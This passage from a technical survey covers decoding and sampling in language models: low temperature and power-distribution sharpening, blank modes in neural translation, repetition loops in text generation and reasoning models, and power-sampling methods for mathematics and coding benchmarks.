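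This is weak evidence for the explanation. Positions that recur so often are mostly openings, where players have many good moves to choose from, so entropy there partly measures their preferences. We would also expect better players to agree more, whatever caused the model to stop improving. The team's artificial classification task isolates the mechanism better. Five labelers each applied an independently distorted version of the correct rule, and the model beat the best of them when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. But the team designed the labelers' errors to be independent, so the task cannot show how independent chess players' errors are.

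All three models ended up near 1500, but a network of this size, playing without a board, can evidently do better. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) had his 210-million-parameter model, CHSM8, play 200 games against each of several others, with both sides always choosing their most probable legal move. CHSM8 was 363 points stronger than the ChessFormer with the 1500 ceiling but only 166 points stronger than Chess-GPT, which puts Chess-GPT roughly 200 points above ChessFormer. Chess-GPT is the same size as ChessFormer and also writes moves character by character, but it learned from other games. This comparison is indirect, and the training may have differed in ways other than the choice of games.

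The Maia networks show a similar leveling off. Zhang and Malach took their inspiration from the version trained on players rated 1100 to 1200, which plays at about 1500; *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives its blitz rating as 1487. Anderson and colleagues compared this version to a committee of 1100-rated players and reported that every version played above its training level. However, Lichess has listed the version trained on 1900-rated players with a rapid rating of only 1751. In a user's test on Lichess, the 1100, 1500 and 1900 versions scored almost the same on puzzles, at 1411, 1434 and 1435.

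These numbers would make sense if the most popular move were usually the same at every level. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), the original Maia study, found that any two versions of Maia choose the same move in 65% to 79% of cases. If so, the most popular move among 1100-rated players is already nearly as good as the most popular move among much stronger players. Stronger individuals make fewer random mistakes, so their play catches up with the quality of the most popular moves, and the mistakes they still make are themselves the most popular moves. Nobody has tested this directly, for example by measuring how often the most popular move is a mistake at each rating.

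### Improvements that need more than sharpening

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform the experts it learned from. One of them, skill denoising, removes errors that vary from expert to expert. The paper tests this with simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. Each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and held independently chosen false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, a language model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, but at temperature 1 it was about as accurate as a single expert. Abreu and colleagues caution that real non-experts often share misconceptions, in which case a majority vote may fail.

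The second route, skill selection, works even then, if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each always right in their own field and always wrong in the other's, and each writes 90% of the text in their own field. On an even mix of questions, each expert scores 50%, but a model that imitates the combined text scores 90% without any sharpening. The earlier proof does not apply here because it assumed that every expert is equally likely to supply the answer to any question. In the simulations, accuracy came close to 100% even when each expert knew 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own subjects.

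The third route, skill generalization, concerns questions that no expert can answer alone, because one expert knows the first of two linked facts and another knows the second. A model with one billion parameters got 34% of these questions right, compared with 20% for shortcuts based on which names occur together. When it wrote out the intermediate fact first, it got more than 60% right. Lowering the temperature can't replace that step, because sharpening can only favor an answer the model already ranks highly.

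To play strong chess, imitation models usually need to calculate ahead. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that imitation models may play worse than expert humans. They made such models stronger in chess and Go by adding a search through future moves that penalizes departures from human play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) also describes imitation models that play worse than the people they copy. A likely reason is that a network without search cannot reproduce moves that players found by calculating ahead, so it adds errors of its own. The theorem, however, assumes that the model fits the players' moves perfectly.

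Better data can also help when a model's move choices can't be sharpened any further. Badanin's model always played its most probable move and reached 1837 on a scale set by Stockfish. After further training on games between players rated at least 2200, it reached 1890, still always playing its most probable move.

Search can produce much larger gains. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a language model to a strong chess network and had the language model analyze the positions that followed the most promising moves. They combined these analyses into a better explanation of the original position, trained the model on that explanation and repeated the process. Over seven rounds, the model's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to that of a typical grandmaster.

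## Low-temperature decoding in translation and open-ended text

A chess position offers a few dozen legal moves, so the most popular one usually holds a large share of the probability. A sentence can have thousands of acceptable translations, each with a tiny share, and a story can continue in far more ways than that. Around 2019 and 2020, researchers found that the most probable translation was often blank, and that highly probable text in stories and news articles tended to repeat one phrase over and over. Ordinary low-temperature decoding almost never produces blank translations, but it does produce repetition, which has reappeared in recent reasoning models.

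### Greedy, beam and exact search

A neural translation system is a language model that also receives the source sentence. Developers long assumed that such a system should return its most probable translation, which greedy decoding often fails to find.

Beam search keeps several partial translations at each step. With a beam size of 10, it starts from the ten most probable first tokens, extends each with every token in the vocabulary and keeps the ten most probable results. It repeats this until the most probable candidate is complete. Beam search can also miss the mode, because it drops the beginning of the most probable translation if ten other beginnings are more probable at an earlier step.

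*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) uses an exact search to find the true mode, the translation the model rates most probable. The search relies on the fact that extending a partial translation never raises its probability. Suppose beam search has already found a complete translation with probability 0.001. Any partial translation whose probability falls below 0.001 cannot lead to a more probable one, so the search discards it. It then explores the remaining branches and raises the threshold whenever it finds a more probable complete translation.

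They translated 2,169 sentences of English news into German with a standard system of the time. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much its words and phrases overlap with those of a human translation.

| Search | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Sentences where it missed the mode | Blank outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam size 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
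| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable output, or mode, was an empty translation for more than half of the sentences, and for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Three systems with other designs also had many empty modes, from 25.8% of sentences for a larger network to 47.7% for an older type. Beam search scored well only because it failed to find the mode. A beam of 100 was ten times slower and came slightly closer to the mode, but its translations were too short and scored lower. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows BLEU peaking at a beam size of 10.

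Forbidding empty translations didn't stop the output from being too short. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many were still only 30% to 50% as long. But when they fixed the length to that of the human translation, on the roughly half of the test set where this was feasible, exact search scored 37.9 and beam search 37.0. So among translations of the right length, the most probable one was good. With a common remedy, dividing the log-likelihood by the length, exact search scored 36.4. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the model itself was at fault, because it failed to account for whether a translation conveys the source's content.

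### How a blank overtakes thousands of good translations

A blank translation, like the blank answer described earlier, becomes the mode because the good outputs split their probability. Suppose a translator has two acceptable options, such as "began" or "started", at each of fourteen points in a sentence. If the model gives a blank output 0.1% probability and splits the rest equally among the 16,384 good translations, the blank is about 16 times as probable as any one of them. Ordinary sampling would still produce a good translation 99.9% of the time.

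The table shows how often a sharpened version of this model would return the blank. The last column assumes that one of the fourteen choices concerns the first word.

| Exponent α | Blank outputs, power distribution | Blank outputs, token-level temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.0002% |
| 4 | 82% | under one in a billion |
| 8 | above 99.99% | under one in a billion |

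The effect of the power distribution depends on the blank's probability relative to each complete translation, while the effect of token-level temperature depends on the end marker's probability relative to each possible first word. The most likely first word has a probability of about one half, so sharpening at the token level makes the blank even rarer. This explains how greedy decoding could produce no blanks while exact search returned them for half of the sentences. It also fits the newer base model's collapse into overly short outputs when Talwar and colleagues sharpened whole texts.

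Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) give a real example in *MAP's not dead yet* of a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand. The translation system gave a blank translation a probability of about one in 2,700, but gave the most probable twelve-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", a probability of only about one in 15,000.

### Competing explanations for bad modes

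Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blamed blank translations on searching for the mode, the single most probable translation, which is called maximum a posteriori or MAP decoding. They built systems that translated between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, then drew 1,000 ordinary samples for each sentence. A blank translation appeared among the samples for 3% to 33% of sentences, depending on the languages and the test, and usually only once in the 1,000. The samples also resembled human translations more closely than beam search outputs did, in length and in their use of words and word pairs. A system whose most probable translation is blank can therefore have learned a great deal about translation.

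They attributed this to the mode holding so little probability that it is "essentially arbitrary". On sentences held out from the training data, the 1,000 samples covered an average of 16% to 58% of the probability, depending on the language pair. On separate test sets for Nepali and Sinhala, they covered less than 1%.

But a mode can be excellent even if its probability is minute. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a model that writes 100-word stories and misspells each word with probability one in ten. A typical story contains ten errors, and only about one in 38,000 has none. But the correct spelling of each word is always the most probable, so the mode has no errors. At α = 4, 98% of the stories would be free of errors even if each word had only one possible misspelling. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) accepts that one shouldn't judge a model by its mode, but argues that the useful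 question is what causes bad modes.

Yoshida and colleagues trace them to "low-entropy distractors", bad outputs that take only a few forms. Suppose a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs, while the others contain one of N equally likely good ones. A perfectly trained model gives each bad output a probability of ε/10 and each good output (1 − ε)/N. The bad outputs are therefore the most probable when

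ε > 10 / (N + 10).

For a short sentence with 20 good translations, a third of the data would have to be bad before the mode, the single most likely output, was bad. A scientific abstract might be written in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, so one bad example in 10²⁹ would be enough. Better training doesn't help here, because the mode of the data itself is bad.

This argument proves that a model can have a blank mode without making any error, but not that real blank modes arise that way. Stahlberg and Byrne's larger network had blank modes for half as many sentences as their standard one. That suggests imperfect learning caused some of the blank modes, although the two systems may have differed in other ways.

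Yoshida and colleagues also found the exact modes of LLaMA-7B, a base model from 2023, for 1,000 instructions. The mode was blank for 70.7% of them. In two versions tuned to follow instructions, using data that always contained full answers, it was blank for 16% (Alpaca) and 7.7% (Guanaco). When LLaMA's mode was not blank, the instruction usually asked for a fact with a single answer, as the arithmetic predicts.

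Their remedy is to rule out the bad outputs first and then look for the most probable of the rest. For translations of up to 12 tokens, they searched exactly for the mode at each length and found that it was nearly always fluent, provided the length left room for a full sentence. For longer texts, they trained a classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the result would have a desired property. By Bayes' rule,

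log p(text | property) = log p(text) + log p(property | text) − constant,

so the program can add the logarithm of the classifier's estimate to the usual beam-search score. With LLaMA-7B, the desired property was a high score from a model that predicts human preferences. Raters preferred the result to ordinary beam search in 55.0% of cases and ordinary beam search in 30.5%. The classifier had learned about quality in general, however, so this test doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing degenerate outputs.

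### Choosing the translation most like the others

Eikema and Aziz proposed using the distribution differently, through minimum Bayes risk decoding. The program draws a set of translations by ordinary sampling and compares each one with all the others, which stand in for the unknown correct translation. It returns the one with the highest average similarity to the rest.

Suppose 30 samples contain two blanks and 28 different translations. On a scale from 0 to 1, any two of those translations have a similarity of 0.5, and a blank and a translation have a similarity of 0. The blank is the most frequent output, but its average similarity to the set is 2/30, or 0.07. Each translation averages (1 + 27 × 0.5)/30, or 0.48, so choosing the output with the highest average similarity yields a translation. Choosing the most frequent output, or mode, is the special case in which similarity is 1 for identical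 outputs and 0 for all others, so two translations that differ by one word count as completely different.

Averaged over the six translation directions, the scores on METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation, were as follows.

| Method | Held-out training sentences | Separate test sets |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary sample | 25.9 | 22.4 |
| Beam search | 29.4 | 28.6 |
| Minimum Bayes risk, 30 samples | 30.2 | 28.8 |
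| Best of 30 samples, chosen with the human translation | 34.8 | 32.0 |

The method gained most when translating into Nepali and Sinhala, for which little training data existed. Between English and German, it scored 34.4 on the test sets, below beam search at 37.1. Eikema and Aziz also used METEOR both to choose the translations and to grade them, which somewhat favored the method. Even so, the results show that a distribution with a useless mode can support good translations. A single sample, taken without any selection, was worse than beam search in every translation direction.

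### Human text is not the most probable text

The opening of a story constrains its continuation far less than a source sentence constrains its translation. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had the base model GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages. They also gave it the opening of a story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, which beam search continued with a sentence about a scientific study and then the name of a Mexican university, repeated until the text reached its length limit. At beam sizes of 64 or more, the model tended to end the text immediately, as the translation systems did.

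They compared the methods by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. A perplexity of 12 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase repeated at least three times in a row. The last column measures quality and variety together, and higher is better.

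| Source of text | Perplexity | Repetitive passages | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% | |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% | |
| Beam size 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% | |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Temperature 1 | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Nucleus sampling, 95% | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

At these averages, the model would assign a greedy passage of 200 tokens about 10¹⁸³ times the probability of a human-written one. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so they regularly use less predictable words that carry more information.

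A statistical effect would create a gap even without that habit. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but a typical sequence has about 60. Similarly, text produced by always choosing the most probable option is atypical of the distribution it comes from.

Unsharpened text had the opposite problem. Its perplexity was nearly twice that of human writing, and it was often incoherent. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens that are individually improbable but together come up often. If the tail held 2% of the probability at each step, a 200-token passage would contain four such tokens on average, and fewer than one passage in 50 would contain none. A little sharpening removes many of these scattered errors, and the combined score was higher at a temperature of 0.9 than at 1.

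Nucleus sampling, which the same paper introduced, removes the tail without sharpening what remains. At each step, it keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen share, here 95%, and draws from them in their original proportions. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later gave a theoretical reason why cutoffs work, proving that discarding all tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token is possible under the true distribution.

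### Ratings that rise and then fall

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) measured how human judgments change with log-likelihood. They asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 GPT-2 continuations of news openings, covering a wide range of likelihoods. Every continuation had 30 tokens, so differences in length cannot explain the results.

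Average ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.14 per token, and then fell. Zhang and colleagues call this decline the likelihood trap. In the paper's examples, which continue an opening about changes to a phone menu, the continuation with a log-likelihood of −229 was a jumble of names and letters, the one at −86 was reasonable, and the one at −23 copied the opening. The exact turning point is uncertain because each point on the curve averages only five texts and the raters often disagreed.

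Fewer than 0.5% of ordinary samples lay beyond the turning point, so in most samples higher likelihood went with higher ratings. This suggests that quality and log-likelihood covary positively at α = 1 and that mild sharpening helps. Stronger sharpening shifts probability to texts beyond the turning point, which ordinary sampling rarely produces. At α = 2, the probability of a repetitive text with a log-likelihood of −14 grows by a factor of e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶, relative to that of a reasonable text at −74.

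To avoid the trap, Zhang and colleagues tried sharpening the distribution over whole texts, with a probability cutoff c at the turning point. They drew ordinary samples, rejected any whose probability p exceeded c, and accepted each of the others with probability (p/c)^(α−1). The accepted texts follow the power distribution below the cutoff. In almost 10,000 rated samples, this method did worse than nucleus sampling, token-level temperature and top-k sampling.

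One likely reason is that a single cutoff did not suit every opening. It removed almost no samples for some openings, but for others it removed nearly half, including the better samples. Token-level temperature also seems to select for something besides total likelihood. When Zhang and colleagues paired texts of equal log-likelihood, raters preferred those generated at a temperature of 0.7 to ordinary samples. Two texts can have the same total even if one contains a very improbable word offset by several predictable ones, whereas low-temperature decoding avoids improbable words at every step. This difference may explain the preference, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

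### How repetition feeds itself

Holtzman and colleagues found that language models assign a repeated phrase a higher probability with each repetition. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones. The increase makes sense because the training data contain some texts that repeat a phrase many times, and a text that has already repeated one three times is more likely than most to be one of them.

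Sharpening makes the loop much harder to leave. Suppose that, after several repetitions, the model gives the next token of the phrase a probability of 0.95 and one alternative 0.05. Ordinary sampling leaves the loop one time in 20. At α = 4, the odds of 19 to 1 become 19⁴ to 1, so sampling leaves about one time in 130,000. Greedy decoding never leaves unless a different token becomes the most probable.

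*Circular Reasoning* (2026) examines the mechanism behind repetition loops in recent models. When a model predicts a token, it attends mostly to the very beginning of the text and to the latest tokens. Once a loop fills the recent text, attention to those tokens rises abnormally, which makes the same continuation even more probable. *LoopGuard* (2026) reports that the same self-reinforcing state occurs in models of many sizes.

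### Reasoning models that loop

Later instruction-tuned models repeated themselves less than GPT-2 did, but the problem came back with reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence occurred at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperature, and looped less often as the temperature rose.

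Smaller models looped more. At the lowest temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model looped in 76% of responses, and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. Models also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B, another small model, looped in 51% of responses to the hardest problems and 13% of responses to the easiest.

OpenThinker3-1.5B learned from the responses of a larger model, QwQ-32B. It looped in 30% of its responses overall, while QwQ-32B looped in 4%. A perfect copy would loop as rarely as QwQ-32B, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in what the smaller model learned.

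They used a maze-like task to show how such errors could cause loops. Each walk leads from a start point to a junction with five paths, only one of which reaches the goal. In the training examples, the next step from the junction was the correct path 70% of the time and a return to the start 30% of the time. Going back is easy to learn, but choosing the right path is hard. A model that can't tell the five paths apart splits the 70% evenly, giving each path 14%, so going back is the most probable action.

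The probability of going back from the junction is then 30% at α = 1, 48% at α = 2 and 81% at α = 4, and greedy decoding goes back every time. At α = 1, the five paths together are more than twice as likely as going back, but sharpening compares going back with each path separately, just as the power distribution compared the blank with each translation. Here the failure occurs within a single token choice, so token-level temperature doesn't prevent it. A small network that Pipis and colleagues trained on this task behaved much as predicted. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal 5.5% of the time, compared with 20% for picking a path at random.

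A second experiment used a task in which nothing was hard to learn. The training walks chose a path at random, followed it to the end and returned to the start if it was wrong. The trained network accidentally gave some paths slightly higher probability than others, and these differences tended to persist from one visit to the next, so greedy decoding kept choosing the same path. The network followed its favored path almost 12 times on average and reached the goal in 44% of cases, compared with about 99% at the higher temperatures tested. When the training walks slightly favored untried paths, the loops disappeared even under greedy decoding.

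Raising the temperature helps in both experiments, but it doesn't correct errors in what the model has learned. In a version of the first task whose training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, the network at temperature 1 needed 67 tokens on average, while a perfect learner would need 25. In the second task, where the errors were small, the network's lengths were almost identical to a perfect learner's. OpenThinker3-1.5B resembles the first case more, since it stopped looping at higher temperatures but still wrote much longer responses than its teacher.

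Pipis and colleagues also tested how little repetition in the training data is enough to start the feedback. They replaced one example in a thousand with a walk that only looped. This hardly changed the network's behavior early in a walk, but once a loop had begun, the probability of continuing it climbed toward 1.

Developers' advice has changed accordingly. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that the usual recommendation for reasoning models is a temperature between 0.6 and 1. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse results on mathematical and reasoning tasks. Google has since told developers to remove the setting from their requests, because two newer models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, ignore it. The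 old advice to use a low temperature for tasks with a single correct answer is therefore unsafe for such models. Their outputs at a temperature of 1 may still be sharpened in some sense, because training can concentrate a model's probabilities before anyone chooses a temperature.

### Temperature and creativity

*Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) tested whether higher temperatures make text more creative by asking people to rate stories that a language model had written at different temperatures. Novelty and incoherence both rose with temperature, and incoherence had the stronger correlation. Both slopes were shallow and only about twice their standard errors, so the study supports at most a small tradeoff between novelty and coherence.

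The formula for temperature suggests why the effect is small. A higher temperature makes all unlikely tokens more probable, whether they would begin an original idea or a meaningless phrase. It also acts on one token at a time, while the originality of a story depends on its plot and characters. If the model strongly favors one kind of plot, many different word choices can still lead to it. Preference training may narrow the range of plots further in chat models.

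### Scores that improve as text gets worse

Researchers often judge generated text by its likelihood under a language model, but sharpening can raise that score without improving the text. Under the power distribution, average log-likelihood never falls as α rises, even if the text gets worse. Text generated by GPT-2 with greedy decoding had far lower perplexity than human writing, yet nearly three quarters of it ended in a loop. Holtzman and colleagues therefore looked for the decoding method whose perplexity was closest to that of human text, rather than the lowest.

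Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?*, showed that such scores can be badly misleading for discrete diffusion language models. These models start with every token hidden or scrambled and fill in many positions at once, over several rounds. To separate sampling errors from learning errors, the team built an artificial language in which each token depended only on the one before, with probabilities estimated from web text. They could then calculate the exact probabilities a perfect model would give and supply them to the sampler.

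Sharpening these probabilities steadily improved two likelihood-based scores, the likelihood under the artificial language itself and perplexity under GPT-2. But how often one token followed another moved further from the true frequencies, and the variety of three-token sequences fell. MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a reference collection, dropped sharply.

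They then repeated the test without diffusion, generating the artificial language one token at a time. Accurate samples had a perplexity of 688.4 under GPT-2, because text in which each token depends only on the previous one makes little sense. At an exponent of 25, the variety of token sequences collapsed and the perplexity was 1.27, a score that would usually indicate almost perfectly fluent text.

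MAUVE detected the damage from sharpening, but it stayed high for several versions of one diffusion method even when their token-to-token frequencies were clearly wrong. Tang and colleagues could see those errors only because they had defined the true probabilities themselves. The true probabilities of human language are unknown, so anyone sharpening a real model needs to check variety and human judgments alongside any likelihood-based score.

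## Power sampling on mathematics, coding and science questions

Programs can check answers to mathematics and programming problems, so researchers can measure whether more likely text is better. In October 2025, Karan and Du tested sampling whole solutions to such problems from a model's power distribution. Without any further training, their models were almost as accurate as models trained with reinforcement learning. Several faster methods followed in 2026. In October 2026, Talwar and colleagues argued that the leading samplers never reach the power distribution, and that their gains come from a simpler search for solutions to which the model assigns high probability.

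### Rewriting a solution block by block

Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio of two texts' probabilities and so avoids computing the total Z. It keeps one text at a time, proposes a change to it, and accepts or rejects the change at random. With enough proposals, each text appears as often as it should under the power distribution, though long texts may need an astronomical number of proposals.

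For a target exponent of α = 4, the sampler works as follows:

1. Write 192 tokens at a token-level temperature of 0.25.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far, and rewrite everything from there to the end of the current block, again at a temperature of 0.25.
3. Accept the new version or keep the old one, according to the rule below.
4. After ten such attempts, write the next 192 tokens and repeat, until the solution ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

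Let y be the current text, y′ the proposed one, and q(y′ | y) the probability of proposing y′ from y. The sampler accepts y′ with probability

min(1, [p(y′)^α × q(y | y′)] / [p(y)^α × q(y′ | y)]).

The factors p^α favor the likelier text, and the factors q correct for the fact that some texts get proposed more often than others.

Because the proposals use a temperature of 1/α, most of this ratio cancels. Token-level temperature divides the powered probabilities at each step by their total, so q is p^α for the rewritten tokens divided by the product of those totals. What remains is

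(product of the totals along the new ending) / (product of the totals along the old ending).

The sum of the next-token probabilities, each raised to the power α, is close to 1 where the model is almost certain of the next token. At α = 4, the sum is 0.125 where the probability is split evenly between two tokens. If a new ending has one more such even split than the old one and is otherwise similar, the sampler accepts it one time in eight. It always accepts the reverse change. In effect, the sampler replaces passages where the model is uncertain of the next token with ones where it is more certain.

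A rewrite replaces half of the existing text on average, so the number of generated tokens grows with the square of the length. For an average solution of 679 tokens, Karan and Du estimate that the method generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The method must also accept or reject each rewrite before starting the next. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) reports running times on MATH500 that were 16 to 28 times those of ordinary sampling.

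### Accuracy with a single answer

Karan and Du tested two base models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and one instruction-tuned model, Phi-3.5-mini. They used MATH500, HumanEval (164 short programming tasks), GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 general requests). On AlpacaEval, GPT-4-turbo compares each response with one of its own, and the score is the tested model's win rate, corrected for length.

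They also compared power sampling with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples several answers to each question, scores them automatically, and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. The GRPO models had trained on mathematics problems from the same collection as MATH500. All scores below are percentages.

| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval |
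|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Plain sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.61 |
| | Temperature 0.25 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.09 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.88 |
| | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.05 |
| | Temperature 0.25 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.29 |
| | Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.59 |
| | GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.62 |
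| Phi-3.5-mini (tuned) | Plain sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 14.82 |
| | Temperature 0.25 | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 | 18.15 |
| | Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 | 17.65 |
| | GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 | 16.74 |

Lowering the temperature alone gives most of power sampling's improvement over plain sampling and requires no extra compute. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gains 25.2 points from power sampling and 19.4 from sampling at a temperature of 0.25. Across the three models, low temperature accounts for 62% to 77% of the gain on both MATH500 and HumanEval. Power sampling adds another 3.0 to 7.8 points on MATH500 and 1.5 to 7.1 on GPQA, but GPQA has only 198 questions, so a single score there has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

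On AlpacaEval, power sampling did best on both Qwen models but slightly worse than low-temperature sampling on Phi. Karan and Du had to raise the proposal temperature to 0.5 for this test, so the settings that suited mathematics did not carry over unchanged to general requests.

The comparison with GRPO is most informative for the Qwen models on MATH500, where GRPO outscored power sampling by 3.4 to 3.7 points. On Phi, GRPO raised MATH500 accuracy by only 0.6 points and lowered HumanEval accuracy from 21.3% to 13.4%, so power sampling's lead of almost 60 points on HumanEval mainly reflects a failed training run.

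The HumanEval baselines are also doubtful. The two Qwen models have identical plain-sampling scores on both HumanEval and GPQA, which would be a strange coincidence. When Azizi and colleagues repeated the HumanEval test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.0% with plain sampling, 72.0% at low temperature and 76.2% with Karan and Du's sampler. The sampler's gain over plain sampling was 12 points, compared with 29 in the original table. For Phi, the order reversed, with 65.9% at low temperature and 62.8% with the sampler. Scores on programming tasks can depend heavily on the prompt and on how the test extracts code from a response, and either could explain these differences.

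Answer format may also affect scores on GPQA. Azizi and colleagues graded answers with a strict parser, and plain sampling from Qwen3-4B scored 19.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Many of its answers must have failed the parser or never reached a choice. Their own sampler raised the score to 35.4%, but some of that gain probably comes from finishing answers properly rather than from better scientific knowledge.

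Karan and Du also varied the number of rewriting attempts per block. With none, the method is the same as low-temperature decoding. Two attempts added 3 to 4 points on MATH500, and going from two to ten added at most another 3 to 4. Among the exponents they tried, α = 4 worked best, but accuracy changed little from α = 2 upward.

### Why looking ahead could help

*Scalable Power Sampling* gives an example of why sharpening whole solutions might improve reasoning more than sharpening tokens. A model has to add 2 and 2, and it starts by either planning, with probability 0.4, or guessing, with probability 0.6. It reaches the right answer 95% of the time when it plans and 55% of the time when it guesses, so plain sampling is right 71% of the time.

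At α = 4, token-level temperature makes the model guess even more often, 84% of the time, because it sharpens the choice of the first token without accounting for what follows. Accuracy rises only to 74%. Power sampling instead sharpens the probabilities of the four complete solutions, which are 0.38 (plan, right), 0.02 (plan, wrong), 0.33 (guess, right) and 0.27 (guess, wrong). After raising these to the fourth power and renormalizing, the model plans 55% of the time and is right 86% of the time.

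This result depends on the plan having only one possible wording. If the model could phrase it in four equally likely ways, each correct planned solution would have probability 0.095. The power distribution at α = 4 would then choose planning only 2% of the time, and accuracy would be 70%, slightly below plain sampling. Careful reasoning can usually be worded in more ways than a bare guess. The argument for looking ahead therefore also requires that correct solutions follow a standard course the model can predict almost word for word, which may well be true of textbook mathematics.

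### Faster samplers

*Scalable Power Sampling* replaces the rewriting with short trial continuations. The method takes the eight most likely candidates for the next stretch of text, generates eight trial continuations of each, and uses their likelihoods to estimate the correction needed to turn token-level temperature sampling into sampling from the power distribution. Averaging only a few trials biases the probabilities, so the method recomputes them with each trial left out in turn and combines the results to cancel most of the bias. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, it took 0.22 minutes per question, compared with 2.5 minutes for Karan and Du's sampler.

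Power-SMC, the method of Azizi and colleagues, writes 64 solutions in parallel. Each carries a weight that measures how well it fits the power distribution compared with how the program generated it. At a temperature of 1/α, the logarithm of this weight is

(1 − α) × (sum of the Rényi entropies of the next-token distributions along the solution),

so a solution loses weight wherever the model was unsure how to continue. Every 64 tokens, the program checks whether a few solutions hold most of the weight. If so, it drops the light ones, duplicates the heavy ones and makes all weights equal again. At the end it draws one solution in proportion to the weights. This is sequential Monte Carlo, a standard technique for tracking distributions that change over time.

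Azizi and colleagues raise α gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens so that the program does not discard alternatives before they have developed. Without this gradual increase, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 76.2% to 74.0%. The gradual start may matter more for models that reason at length. They observed that strong sharpening from the first token tended to cut reasoning short in Qwen3-4B, which had been tuned for reasoning. Low temperature reduced the model's HumanEval score from 46.8% to 40.8%, while Power-SMC raised it to 50.6%.

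*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies Karan and Du's rewriting selectively. Models write most of a solution with near certainty and are uncertain at a few points. On HumanEval, 57% of blocks contained no uncertain tokens. The method skips these blocks, starts its rewrites just before uncertain tokens, and tries five versions at a time.

The table compares the four samplers on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with scores from each method's own paper.

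| Sampler | MATH500 | HumanEval | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karan and Du, rewriting | 74.8% | 57.3% | 8.8 times the tokens of ordinary sampling |
| *Scalable Power Sampling*, trial continuations | 75.8% | 60.4% | 2.5 to 3.5 times the running time |
| Azizi and colleagues, parallel solutions | 76.1% | 64.0% | 1.5 times the running time |
| Guo and colleagues, selective rewriting | 75.8% | 62.2% | up to 12.6 times faster than Karan and Du's sampler |

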